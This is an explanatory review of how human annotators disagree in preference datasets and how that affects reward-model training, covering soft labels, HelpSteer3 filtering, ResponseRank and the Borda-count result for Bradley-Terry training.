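Aroyo and Welty don't regard all disagreement as informative. They mark a worker as unreliable if the worker keeps disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agrees with any individual colleague. They first set aside the least clear sentences so that workers aren't penalized for being assigned them. They needed at least 15 workers per sentence before the distribution of answers stabilized, several times the size of the panels that compare AI responses.

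Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" as a neutral term for differences that come from disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers. A later survey, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), sorts the causes into those in the data, the task and the annotator. This division is useful to developers because they can rewrite an ambiguous prompt or a vague instruction, but can't remove differences between annotators that way.

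### Do soft labels train better classifiers?

If split votes carry information, a classifier trained on them as "soft labels" should outperform one trained on majority labels. *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), compared training methods across language and image tasks. Soft labels did better than majority labels, and even expert "gold" labels, on large datasets with many judgements per item from good annotators. On other datasets, a combination of gold and soft labels generally did best at picking the single right answer. Preference datasets may well fall into the second group, since they have three to five votes per pair.

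Two studies from 2026 had differing results. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had at least three annotators check each of 1,482 tweets about covid or immigration for enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unsaid. They trained one language model on the majority labels and another of the same design on probabilities from the Dawid-Skene method. On held-out tweets, the macro-F1 score, which averages performance over both classes and has a maximum of 1, was 0.647 with majority labels and 0.676 with the probabilities.

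The improvement came from finding more of the enthymemes, 71 per cent rather than 61. In a test set of 149 tweets, that is about five more enthymemes, and the second model also wrongly flagged about two more of the other tweets. Cross-validation on the remaining 1,333 tweets showed a smaller gain, from 0.676 to 0.694. The two models also used different loss functions, which may explain part of the improvement. Dawid-Skene probabilities still assume one true answer per tweet, so the result supports keeping uncertainty about that answer but doesn't test whether a model benefits from learning that people hold different opinions.

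The same dataset shows how much a vote share can depend on who is on the panel. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everybody agrees, ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches of tweets. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of this variation to which three annotators worked on a batch, since the topics were the same. Tiredness also played a part, as the annotators said their work got noticeably worse after two hours in a day.

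In the second study, hard labels gave better results than soft labels. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three annotators mark which of eight emotions they found in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, and how intense each emotion was. The hard labels were unusual because they counted an emotion as present if even one annotator had chosen it. A model trained on these labels reached a macro-F1 of 0.616, compared with 0.589 for one trained on vote shares and 0.607 for one trained on vote shares weighted by intensity.

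However, the hard-label model came last when Ohman and Koufakou measured how well the predicted probabilities matched the soft targets. It scored 0.681, compared with 0.577 for the vote-share model and 0.548 for the intensity-weighted model (lower is better). Hard labels did best when the measure counted yes-or-no decisions, and soft labels did better when it compared probabilities, roughly as one would expect. The results come from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

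Missing labels can also look like disagreement. One of the three Hemingway readers labelled only 184 sentences and left nearly all the others blank. If a blank counts as "no emotion", her F1 agreement with the other two readers is about 0.08. On the sentences she did label, it is between 0.38 and 0.40, not far below the 0.49 between the other two.

### What people disagree about in AI responses

Agreement varies widely between tasks. Annotators agreed unanimously on 86 per cent of the items in a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, but on only 42 per cent in a dataset of offensive tweets (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the Gap*). For comparisons of AI responses, the most detailed figures come from *Diverging Preferences*, which obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It also included the samples with the highest disagreement, which the HelpSteer2 release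 had left out.

A pair counts as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them found a response significantly better. In MultiPref, annotators marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, they scored each response from 1 to 5, and a difference of two points or more counts as significant. Preferences diverge on about 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, including some where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

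These rates alone don't refute the view that disagreement is error. If four annotators each answered questions with a definite answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, they would split on 59 per cent of pairs. At 90 per cent accuracy, they would still split on 34 per cent. Finding out why annotators disagreed requires looking at the pairs themselves.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

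| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
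| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one prompt, the user asked whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift. The first response was 356 words long and the second 53, and which is better depends on how much the reader wanted to know. In another, the user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other printed a command prompt for the user to type into. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so an annotator choosing between them is partly judging what the user meant.

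*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotator error. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to. Its "errors" are faults in the responses that some annotators noticed and others missed or thought unimportant. It has no row for annotators who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button, so the coding could not have found such mistakes. Nearly any two responses also differ in length or layout, so a coder can nearly always find a sensible reason for a disagreement. Comparing these pairs with ones on which all annotators agreed would have shown whether differences in length are more common where annotators disagree.

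The samples are also small. Even with 100 pairs, a figure of 38 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The coders also did not always agree on why the annotators had disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Still, verbosity was the most common reason for disagreement in both datasets, and an answer about necklaces probably has no single correct length.

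### Answers made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that annotators always have an opinion to report, which both proponents and critics of the error view assume. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question twice, months apart. Survey researchers say such people have non-attitudes, meaning that they have no opinion but answer anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and might construct a different one tomorrow.

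PRISM, the collection of conversations with people from many countries, contains some exchanges that the same person scored more than once. One annotator scored a standard reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures, such as careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are among annotators' answers generally.

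Estimates of how often annotators are inconsistent depend on which items are compared. In PRISM, the same person's scores differed by 15 points or more in 20 per cent of 683 pairs of near-identical items. In a robustness check with a much larger pool of comparisons, the figure was 55 per cent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect majority labels. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured each person's inconsistency on a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by dividing the variation in that person's ratings of prompts on the theme by the variation in their ratings of randomly chosen prompts. They then drew random panels of five annotators and labelled a prompt harmful if the majority rated it above 50. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6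 per cent of prompts.

The labels changed because the more consistent half of the annotators were also stricter, by 13.2 points on average. Suppose a panel rates a borderline prompt 30, 40, 45, 60 and 70, and so calls it harmless by three votes to two. If every rating were 13 points higher, the panel would call it harmful by four votes to one.

The filtered labels may not be better, because the measure compares an annotator's ratings of different prompts on one theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who rates instructions for stalking at 95 and a question about privacy law at 5 is right to distinguish them, but looks less consistent than one who rates everything to do with privacy at 80. The filter may therefore remove people who draw distinctions and keep people who object to the whole subject. The 18.6 per cent figure does show that harm labels from small panels depend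 heavily on which annotators the developer counts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

They also accept that a constructed preference can be a legitimate training signal. If someone picks A in 75 per cent of contexts because different good reasons come to mind each time, that share reflects a weak preference, and a developer can justify training on it. The share is worthless if the person has no preference, and misleading if the answers depend on the wording of the question or the order of the responses.

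Some persistent disagreements come from different interpretations of the instructions rather than different preferences between responses. When the instructions ask for the more helpful response, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. They could agree about which response is more informative and which is more supportive, and still vote differently whenever those are different responses.

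### When several responses are acceptable

Annotators asked which of two responses is better may pick one even if they would be happy with both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that says when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. Someone from Sabah might well accept both dates but prefer 1963. A majority label marks one answer as better and the other as worse.

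To see how often this happens, Chua and colleagues asked about each response separately instead of forcing a choice. For each of 107 prompts, three participants from a group of 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three responses was acceptable. Participants accepted more than one response to a prompt 70 per cent of the time. On 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two of the three participants accepted two or more responses. Chua and colleagues conclude that forced choices can produce a single winner even when annotators find several responses acceptable.

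The 79 per cent figure is high largely because participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The evidence that the rejected runners-up reflect coherent local points of view comes instead from the participants' written reasons, and the paper gives a handful of examples. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is among Malaysians, let alone elsewhere.

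For vote shares, the 70 per cent matters more. Suppose all annotators find both responses good, but three out of four pick the shorter one if forced to choose. The vote share is 75 per cent and the best-fitting reward gap is 1.10, the same as if three quarters of them had found the longer response unacceptable. MultiPref lets annotators declare a tie, which catches some of these cases but doesn't distinguish two good responses from two bad ones.

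### Choosing a target for a 3–1 vote

The same three votes to one can therefore call for quite different training targets.

| Cause of the split | Typical evidence | Treatment of the 0.75 share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about a fact | Someone can check the answer | Replace it with the probability that A is correct, which is 0.94 if everyone is right 80% of the time |
| Wavering over a small difference | People change their answers when asked again | Keep it as a measure of the gap, if the noise is similar across pairs |
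| Ambiguous prompt | Each response fits a different reading | Collect votes for each reading separately, or reward a clarifying question |
| Vague instructions | Annotators explain the criterion differently | Discard it, rewrite the instructions and ask again |
| Firm differences of taste | People repeat their answers and understand the question alike | Keep it as the proportion who prefer A, but not as a measure of quality |
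| No preference | People accept both responses, or answer at random | Record a tie if both are equally good, and exclude random answers |

Annotators can disagree about a single pair for several of these reasons at once. If the longer response about necklaces also contained a factual error, the annotators who like long answers and the annotators who missed the error would both vote for it. Correcting for error first, by checking the facts or using experts, makes the vote share a better measure of taste.

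Asking some questions twice adds little to the cost of labelling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8 per cent of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. At 50 cents per judgement, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 judgements adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Repeats expose people who answer at random, but not people who each apply their own meaning of "helpful" consistently. To find the second group, a developer has to ask annotators what they took the question to mean.

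## Do agreement and strength of preference go together in real data?

Some datasets record how strongly each annotator preferred one response over the other, so researchers can check whether vote shares track preference strength. Suppose all annotators perceive the same gap between two responses, and their votes differ only because of random noise in their choices. Pairs with stronger recorded preferences should then show more agreement, because noise seldom reverses a large gap. For the same reason, annotators should rarely have strong preferences for opposite responses.

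Suppose the noise scale is 1 and annotators call a response significantly better when the difference they perceive at that moment exceeds 2. If the true gap is 2 in favour of A, half the annotators will call A significantly better, and only about one in 56 will call B significantly better. If annotators instead differ in taste, strong preferences for each response can be common.

### An audit of HelpSteer3

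*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. Each rated one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and could not declare a tie.

Khorasani and colleagues used these strength labels to test whether stronger preferences come with more agreement. For each pair, they hid each annotator's judgement in turn and kept the case only if all the others preferred the same response. They averaged the others' strength labels on a scale from 1 to 3, then checked whether the hidden annotator also preferred that response. This gave 7,165 votes from 2,467 pairs.

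| Average strength reported by the others | Hidden votes | Hidden annotator agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference in agreement between pairs with high and low strength is 3.65 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.98 to 4.32. Strength and agreement have a correlation of 0.29 across pairs. When Khorasani and colleagues shuffled the strengths among pairs 10,000 times, no shuffle produced a correlation that high. A larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 hidden votes, gave a correlation of 0.30 and a difference of 4.2 points. The results met every criterion the team had set in advance.

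Hiding a vote keeps the test from being circular, because the strength score excludes the hidden vote. But requiring the other annotators to agree also excludes much of the disagreement. With three annotators, a pair on which all three agree provides three hidden votes. A pair split two to one provides only one, because hiding either majority vote leaves two annotators who disagree. With four annotators, a two-two split would provide none. Khorasani and colleagues therefore describe the result as conditional on agreement among the other annotators, and warn that the 100 per cent rates do not mean that everyone in HelpSteer3 agrees.

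### The dataset had already lost its strong disagreements

A more serious limitation is that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA kept only the three annotations per pair that agreed most with one another. They dropped the pair if these three still differed by more than 2 points on the scale from −3 to 3, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that some annotators had missed something important.

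The scale has no zero, so "slightly better" for A and "slightly better" for B are 2 points apart, and the filter keeps such a pair. If one annotator finds A slightly better and another finds B better, their labels are 3 points apart and the filter removes the pair. Annotators in the release therefore disagree about which response is better only when they all answered "slightly better". Whenever a hidden annotator in the audit disagrees with the other two, those two must have an average strength of exactly 1. The filter thus guarantees the 100 per cent agreement rates at middle and high strength, and it makes the correlation positive as long as any disagreement remains.

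Even annotators who answer at random would produce this pattern. Suppose three people each toss a coin to choose a response and pick one of the three strengths at random. After the same filter, agreement in the audit would be 90 per cent at low strength and 100 per cent at middle and high strength.

The published counts fit this explanation. In the audit, 118 hidden votes disagreed with the rest, each from a different pair. The other 2,349 pairs were unanimous and supplied three votes each, bringing the total to 7,165. Fewer than 5 per cent of the pairs contain any disagreement.

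The filter can also make a contested pair look unanimous. Suppose two annotators find A better, one finds A slightly better, one finds B better, and one finds B much better. The three annotations closest to one another all favor A, so the filter keeps those three and the released pair has no votes for B.

Wang and colleagues average the three retained scores and round to the nearest whole number to get the final label. Two votes of +1 and one of −1 average 0.33, which rounds to a tie, and they leave ties out of reward model training. The retained votes are therefore unanimous for every pair with a winner. The vote share is the same whether the annotators found the winner slightly or much better, so a soft label based on it would contain no information about strength of preference.

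NVIDIA filtered its previous dataset in a similar way. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five annotations per sample, kept the three that agreed most and excluded about half of all annotations. After this filtering, agreement on helpfulness was 0.706 on weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. *Diverging Preferences* reports 0.389 with all the annotations restored.

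The audit therefore does not show that strength and agreement go together. Repeating it on MultiPref would be more informative, because that dataset keeps all four annotations of each pair along with their strength labels.

### Strong preferences on both sides

*Diverging Preferences* used the unfiltered annotations of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so it could count the pairs that a filter for agreement removes. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred each response. (The paper prints the MultiPref figure as 0.11%, evidently a slip, since 74 of its 500 test pairs belong to this group.)

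These pairs make up 28 per cent of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 62 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. The figures are not directly comparable, because MultiPref annotators stated how strong their preference was, while in HelpSteer2 the strength is the difference between two scores.

*Diverging Preferences* also charts how often each combination of labels occurs when two annotators judge the same pair of responses. The labels range from a significant preference for one response to a significant preference for the other. Weighted kappa summarises such a chart in one number, which is 0.268 for MultiPref. Because the two annotators are interchangeable, this number is nearly equal to the ordinary correlation between their labels, so one annotator's label predicts only about 7 per cent of the variance in another's. For HelpSteer2, it predicts 15 per cent of the variance.

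At 11 per cent, pairs with significant preferences on both sides are rarer than random labelling would produce, but not by a large factor. Kaufmann and colleagues report that 26 per cent of MultiPref annotations are ties, and their other figures imply that between a third and a half of the rest are significant preferences. If four annotators drew their labels at random with these frequencies, 14 to 27 per cent of pairs would have significant preferences on both sides.

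The 11 per cent figure alone does not prove that people have different tastes, because a model in which annotators share a single gap for each pair and differ only by noise can also account for it. If the noise is normally distributed and large enough to match the observed correlation, the model predicts that roughly 5 to 13 per cent of pairs will have significant preferences on both sides.

But the noise in such a model would have to account for about 70 per cent of the variation in how annotators perceive the pairs, and people would often reverse a significant preference if asked again. Only asking the same annotators about the same pairs again could rule this out, though the most common causes of disagreement in these datasets, such as length and format, look more like lasting tastes than noise. Under either explanation, one annotator's significant preference is weak evidence of what another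 will prefer.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

If a signal such as agreement carries information about preference strength, training a reward model with it should improve the model. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this with a method called ResponseRank. It uses only the order of the signal's values, so a developer does not have to decide how much larger the reward gap should be for a strong preference than for a weak one.

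The method sorts a small group of comparisons from strongest to weakest. It adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom, then trains the reward model to reproduce this order with its reward gaps. The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings by choosing the top item first, then the next from those that remain. For two comparisons, let s₁ be the winner's lead over the loser in the stronger one and s₂ the lead in the weaker one. The probability of the correct ranking is

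P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

and the loss is −log P. The 1 in each denominator belongs to the artificial item, which keeps the leads positive, so that the recorded winner scores higher than the loser. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

If a reward model gives the stronger comparison a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, the ResponseRank loss is 0.72. If the model swaps the gaps, the loss rises to 1.53. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases, because it depends only on the gaps, not on which preference was stronger.

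Signals of preference strength are often comparable only within a limited group. A ten-second response from a fast annotator may indicate the same strength as a thirty-second response from a slow one, so ResponseRank can restrict each ranking to comparisons by the same annotator. Similarly, average strength labels cluster around "better" in most of HelpSteer3 but around a tie in the multilingual part, which another company's annotators labelled. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

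### Agreement, strength labels and response time

Kaufmann and colleagues compared three signals on MultiPref. To imitate ordinary preference data, they used one of each pair's four annotations, chosen at random, as the training label. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and repeated the experiment 30 times with different splits of the data. They tested the models mainly on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that measures how well reward models identify better responses and uses prompts from outside MultiPref.

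| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score | Difference from Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 | |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Strength label from one annotator | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |

The gain from agreement is well outside the margin of error. The gain from strength labels could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), but the labels did much better than random rankings, which suggests they contain some information.

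Response time did no better than random. Researchers expect people to decide faster when they have a strong preference, but the correlation between response time and agreement in MultiPref was only −0.05, or −0.08 when each annotator was compared only with themselves. The recorded time also included other ratings and written justifications, and it correlated much more strongly with text length (typically 0.47 for a single annotator). A dataset that timed only the choice might give a different result.

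Agreement and strength labels were not compared on equal terms. The agreement score draws on four people, while the strength label comes from one. MultiPref has only two levels of strength, so ResponseRank could form rankings of at most two comparisons from the labels. A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label and received ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Rankings by agreement had 4.6 comparisons on average. Longer agreement rankings did better, although rankings of two already beat Bradley-Terry.

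The agreement score also includes strength labels. Kaufmann and colleagues count a significant preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtract the total for one response from the total for the other, take the absolute value and divide by four. The score is therefore the size of the average signed strength label, not a pure vote share. Changing the value of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference, which suggests the votes contribute more to the gain than the strength labels.

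Measuring agreement also requires extra annotations. ResponseRank used agreement to match the final Bradley-Terry score on RewardBench 2 with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But each pair needed four annotations instead of one, so the smaller dataset took 2.8 times as many annotations in total. Kaufmann and colleagues present their use of agreement as a proof of concept for a clean signal.

### Does agreement measure intensity or reliability?

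The gain from agreement would support the intensity reading only if it came from better information about how much people care. But the agreement score also indicates how reliable each training label is, which could explain the gain instead. The label is one annotation out of four, so it always matches the majority if the vote was four to nil, but contradicts it a quarter of the time if the vote was three to one.

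The ResponseRank loss uses this directly. When training starts and both gaps in a ranking of two are zero, the slope of the loss is −0.67 for the comparison with more agreement and −0.17 for the one with less, so the first label pushes the reward model four times as hard as the second. In Bradley-Terry training, the slope is −0.5 for both. In a ranking of five, the slope of the ResponseRank loss for the comparison with the least agreement is +0.45, so the loss at first pushes the model away from that label.

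Trusting labels in proportion to agreement would help even if everyone cared equally about every pair. Suppose annotators compare answers to arithmetic questions and make more mistakes on the harder ones. When agreement on a question is high, a randomly drawn label is probably correct. The model learns more from these labels, although a wrong answer may matter just as much on a hard question as on an easy one.

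Several of the results bear on which explanation is right, but none is decisive:

- On RewardBench 2, the improvement was largest in three categories: safety, mathematics, and questions with several equally correct answers. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, which fits the reliability explanation. Questions with several correct answers reward a model for keeping small gaps small, which fits the intensity explanation somewhat better.
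- Using agreement as a soft label in the Bradley-Terry loss raised the score by only 0.5 points (p = 0.31). This is the most direct way to turn agreement into a reward gap, so the small gain is discouraging for the intensity explanation. But soft labels also reduce the influence of unreliable labels, so the reliability explanation would predict a gain as well.
- Kaufmann and colleagues also tried a signed score that showed when the training label contradicted the average opinion. If reliability were all that mattered, this should have helped. It slightly improved accuracy on MultiPref itself but lowered the RewardBench 2 score, and both effects were small.
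- On held-out MultiPref pairs, even random rankings gave 72.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.9 for Bradley-Terry after the same amount of training. The ranking loss seems to reduce overfitting there regardless of what the signal means.

RewardBench 2 results can't settle whether agreement and strength of preference go together, because the benchmark mainly tests whether the better response gets the higher score. A reward model can do well on it even if the gaps between its scores have little to do with how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

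Kaufmann and colleagues did measure the gaps in simulations. They generated choices and response times from known utilities, then correlated the sizes of the learned and true gaps. With noisy choices, replacing Bradley-Terry with ResponseRank raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.68 in one simulation and from 0.50 to 0.56 in another. ResponseRank can therefore recover intensity from a signal that depends on intensity, but the simulations do not show that agreement in MultiPref is such a signal. Testing that would require an independent measure of intensity for the same pairs, such as how much annotators would pay for the better response.

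### When agreement can stand in for strength

The agreement score is easier to interpret next to the average strength of the same four annotations, calculated without regard to which response each person preferred.

| Panel of four | Agreement score | Average strength |
|---|---|---|
| Four significant preferences for A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four slight preferences for A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three significant preferences for A, one for B | 0.50 | 1.00 |
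| Two significant preferences for each response | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two slight preferences for each response | 0 | 0.50 |
| Four ties | 0 | 0 |

Agreement can never exceed average strength, because opposing votes cancel in the agreement score but add up in the average strength. The difference is twice the smaller side's total, divided by the number of annotators, so the two scores are equal exactly when nobody opposes the majority. For three significant preferences against one, the difference is 2 × 1 / 4, or 0.5.

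For ordinary pairs, where annotators want roughly the same thing and differ mainly through noise, agreement is a reasonable partial proxy for strength, good enough to sort the pairs roughly into stronger and weaker preferences. A plain vote share is a cruder proxy because it can't exceed 1, so four slight preferences for a response produce the same value as four significant ones.

Agreement fails as a proxy for strength of preference on polarised pairs, where people split into two camps with strong opposing preferences. Ranking by agreement puts these pairs at the bottom, next to pairs that nobody cares about, so ResponseRank would train the reward model to keep the gap between the two responses' rewards small. A small gap may be a sensible compromise between the camps, but it understates how much the choice matters to the people in them.

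If every annotator also gives a strength label, a developer can find the polarised pairs by looking for those where annotators significantly prefer opposite responses. In MultiPref, this would set aside 11 per cent of the pairs for separate treatment.

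## What does a reward model trained on votes from many people maximise?

For a single pair of responses, the best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of the vote share. But a prompt has many possible responses, and a reward model gives each one a single score. When annotators want different things, usually no set of scores matches every vote share, so training produces a compromise that follows the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

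### Training ranks responses by Borda count

A response's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other candidates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count when the votes depend on information missing from the reward model's input. This missing information, which they call hidden context, can be the voter's identity, a passing lapse of judgement, or the criterion the annotator applied.

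One of their proofs uses three responses and a population in which everybody always votes for the response they like better.

| Share of annotators | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A wins 60 per cent of the vote against B and 60 per cent against C, while B wins 90 per cent against C. The average share across the two matchups is 60 per cent for A, 65 per cent for B and 25 per cent for C, so the reward model gives B the highest score. Yet a majority prefers A to each of the others, and A has more than twice B's average utility.

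The proof starts from the slope of the loss, which for one pair is the predicted probability minus the vote share. A response that appears in several pairs has only one score, so the slopes from all its pairs add up. Training reaches the minimum when the sum is zero for every response, which means that for response A

sum over opponents c of σ(r(A) − r(c)) = sum over opponents c of A's vote share against c

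The predictions must match each response's total share, but they can be wrong about every pair. In the example, the best scores are 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Vote share | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

All three predictions are off by 14 points, but A's two figures add up to 120 per cent in both columns. Raising a response's score raises its predicted share against every opponent, so a response with a higher score also has a higher predicted total. The predicted totals equal the actual ones, so the scores rank the responses in Borda order.

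Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rank the players in a tournament. They add that the higher a response's Borda count, the larger the factor by which the next stage of training raises the chatbot's probability of giving it.

The theorem assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often, that there are unlimited votes, and that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. A real reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, and this can break even the most basic property of a voting rule, that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response should score higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that this happens for some sets of responses when the reward model is linear in fixed features of the text, because the parameters that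 best fit the other comparisons reverse the unanimous one.

### Popular and valuable responses

To show what can go wrong, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of the users come from high-income families, most of the votes will be against showing it.

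The example gives no utilities, but plausible ones would be −1 for each high-income student, who finds the information slightly annoying, and +10 for each of the others. The average effect is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so mentioning the grant benefits students as a group. But it gets only 20 per cent of the votes, so the best-fitting reward gap is −1.39. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, the later stage of training divides the chatbot's odds of mentioning the grant by 4^10, or about a million.

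Choice noise would weaken this result but not reverse it. If all students' choices have a noise scale of 1, some mildly annoyed students will vote for the information anyway, raising its share of the vote to 42 per cent. The gap shrinks to −0.34, and the odds fall by a factor of about 31.

The same thing can happen when the hidden context is a criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some labels mark the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They had a language model relabel half the data so that the prompt no longer revealed the criterion. Then they tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained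 on harmlessness labels and 25 per cent for the model trained on both. A harmful answer is often the more helpful one, and the labels do not record that avoiding harm matters more than being helpful.

### When the ranking matches average utility

Borda count and average utility sometimes rank responses the same way. A person's utility for a response can be written as the population average plus that person's departure from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training ranks responses by average utility if the departures for all responses are independent draws from one distribution that meets a mild condition, as normal and uniform distributions do. Intuitively, the departures then give no response an advantage, so a response with a higher average always wins more comparisons.

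Random slips fit this description fairly well, but lasting tastes often do not. Someone who dislikes long answers dislikes all of them, so that person's departures are related. In the Pell Grant example, the departures are −2.2 for most students and +8.8 for the rest if the chatbot mentions the grant, and zero if it doesn't. The theorem's condition is sufficient, so the ranking can still be right when the condition fails, but it isn't guaranteed to be. Even when the condition holds, the theorem covers only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

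A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how far the Borda count can diverge from average utility. They number the responses from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everybody's utility equals the response's number. From 0.8 upwards, half the people get twice the number and half get nothing, so the average still equals the number. A reward model trained the standard way closely followed the Borda count. Response 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda count is 0.55, the same as response 0.45's.

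A better algorithm could not fix this, because anonymous votes do not always determine which response has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses, A and B, where everyone's utility for A is 0. In one population, half the people value B at +3 and half at −1, for an average of +1. In another, half value B at +1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. If people always vote for what they prefer, the vote is tied in both populations. An algorithm given only the votes must therefore rank A and B the same way in both, and it will be wrong in at least one. Halpern and colleagues note that noise in people's choices does not remove the problem, because the logistic curve is not a straight line.

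### Utilities become percentiles

What information about strength of preference survives? For people who never waver, Siththaranjan and colleagues derive an identity:

Borda count of A = average over people of F_i(u_i(A))

Here F_i converts person i's utility for A into a percentile, the fraction of candidate responses the person likes less than A, with ties counting half. Average utility is the same formula without the conversion.

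Percentiles compress extreme values. If one person's utilities are roughly normally distributed across the candidates, a response gains 34 percentile points by improving from average to one standard deviation above it, but only 2 points by improving from two standard deviations above average to three. Converting to percentiles also puts everyone on the same range, so a person whose utilities all lie between 4.9 and 5.1 has as much influence as one whose utilities run from 0 to 10.

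A response's percentile depends on the other candidates, so the winner does too. In the example with A, B and C, the 60 per cent who prefer A to B rank no other response between them. The 30 per cent who like B best and A least rank C between them, so their preference for B over A counts double. That gives B a lead of 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.1 places in the average ranking. Borda count thus treats the number of responses between A and B as a rough measure of how much better one is than the other. This measure is poor here, because A's supporters prefer it to B by 7 units and nobody prefers B to A by more than 3.

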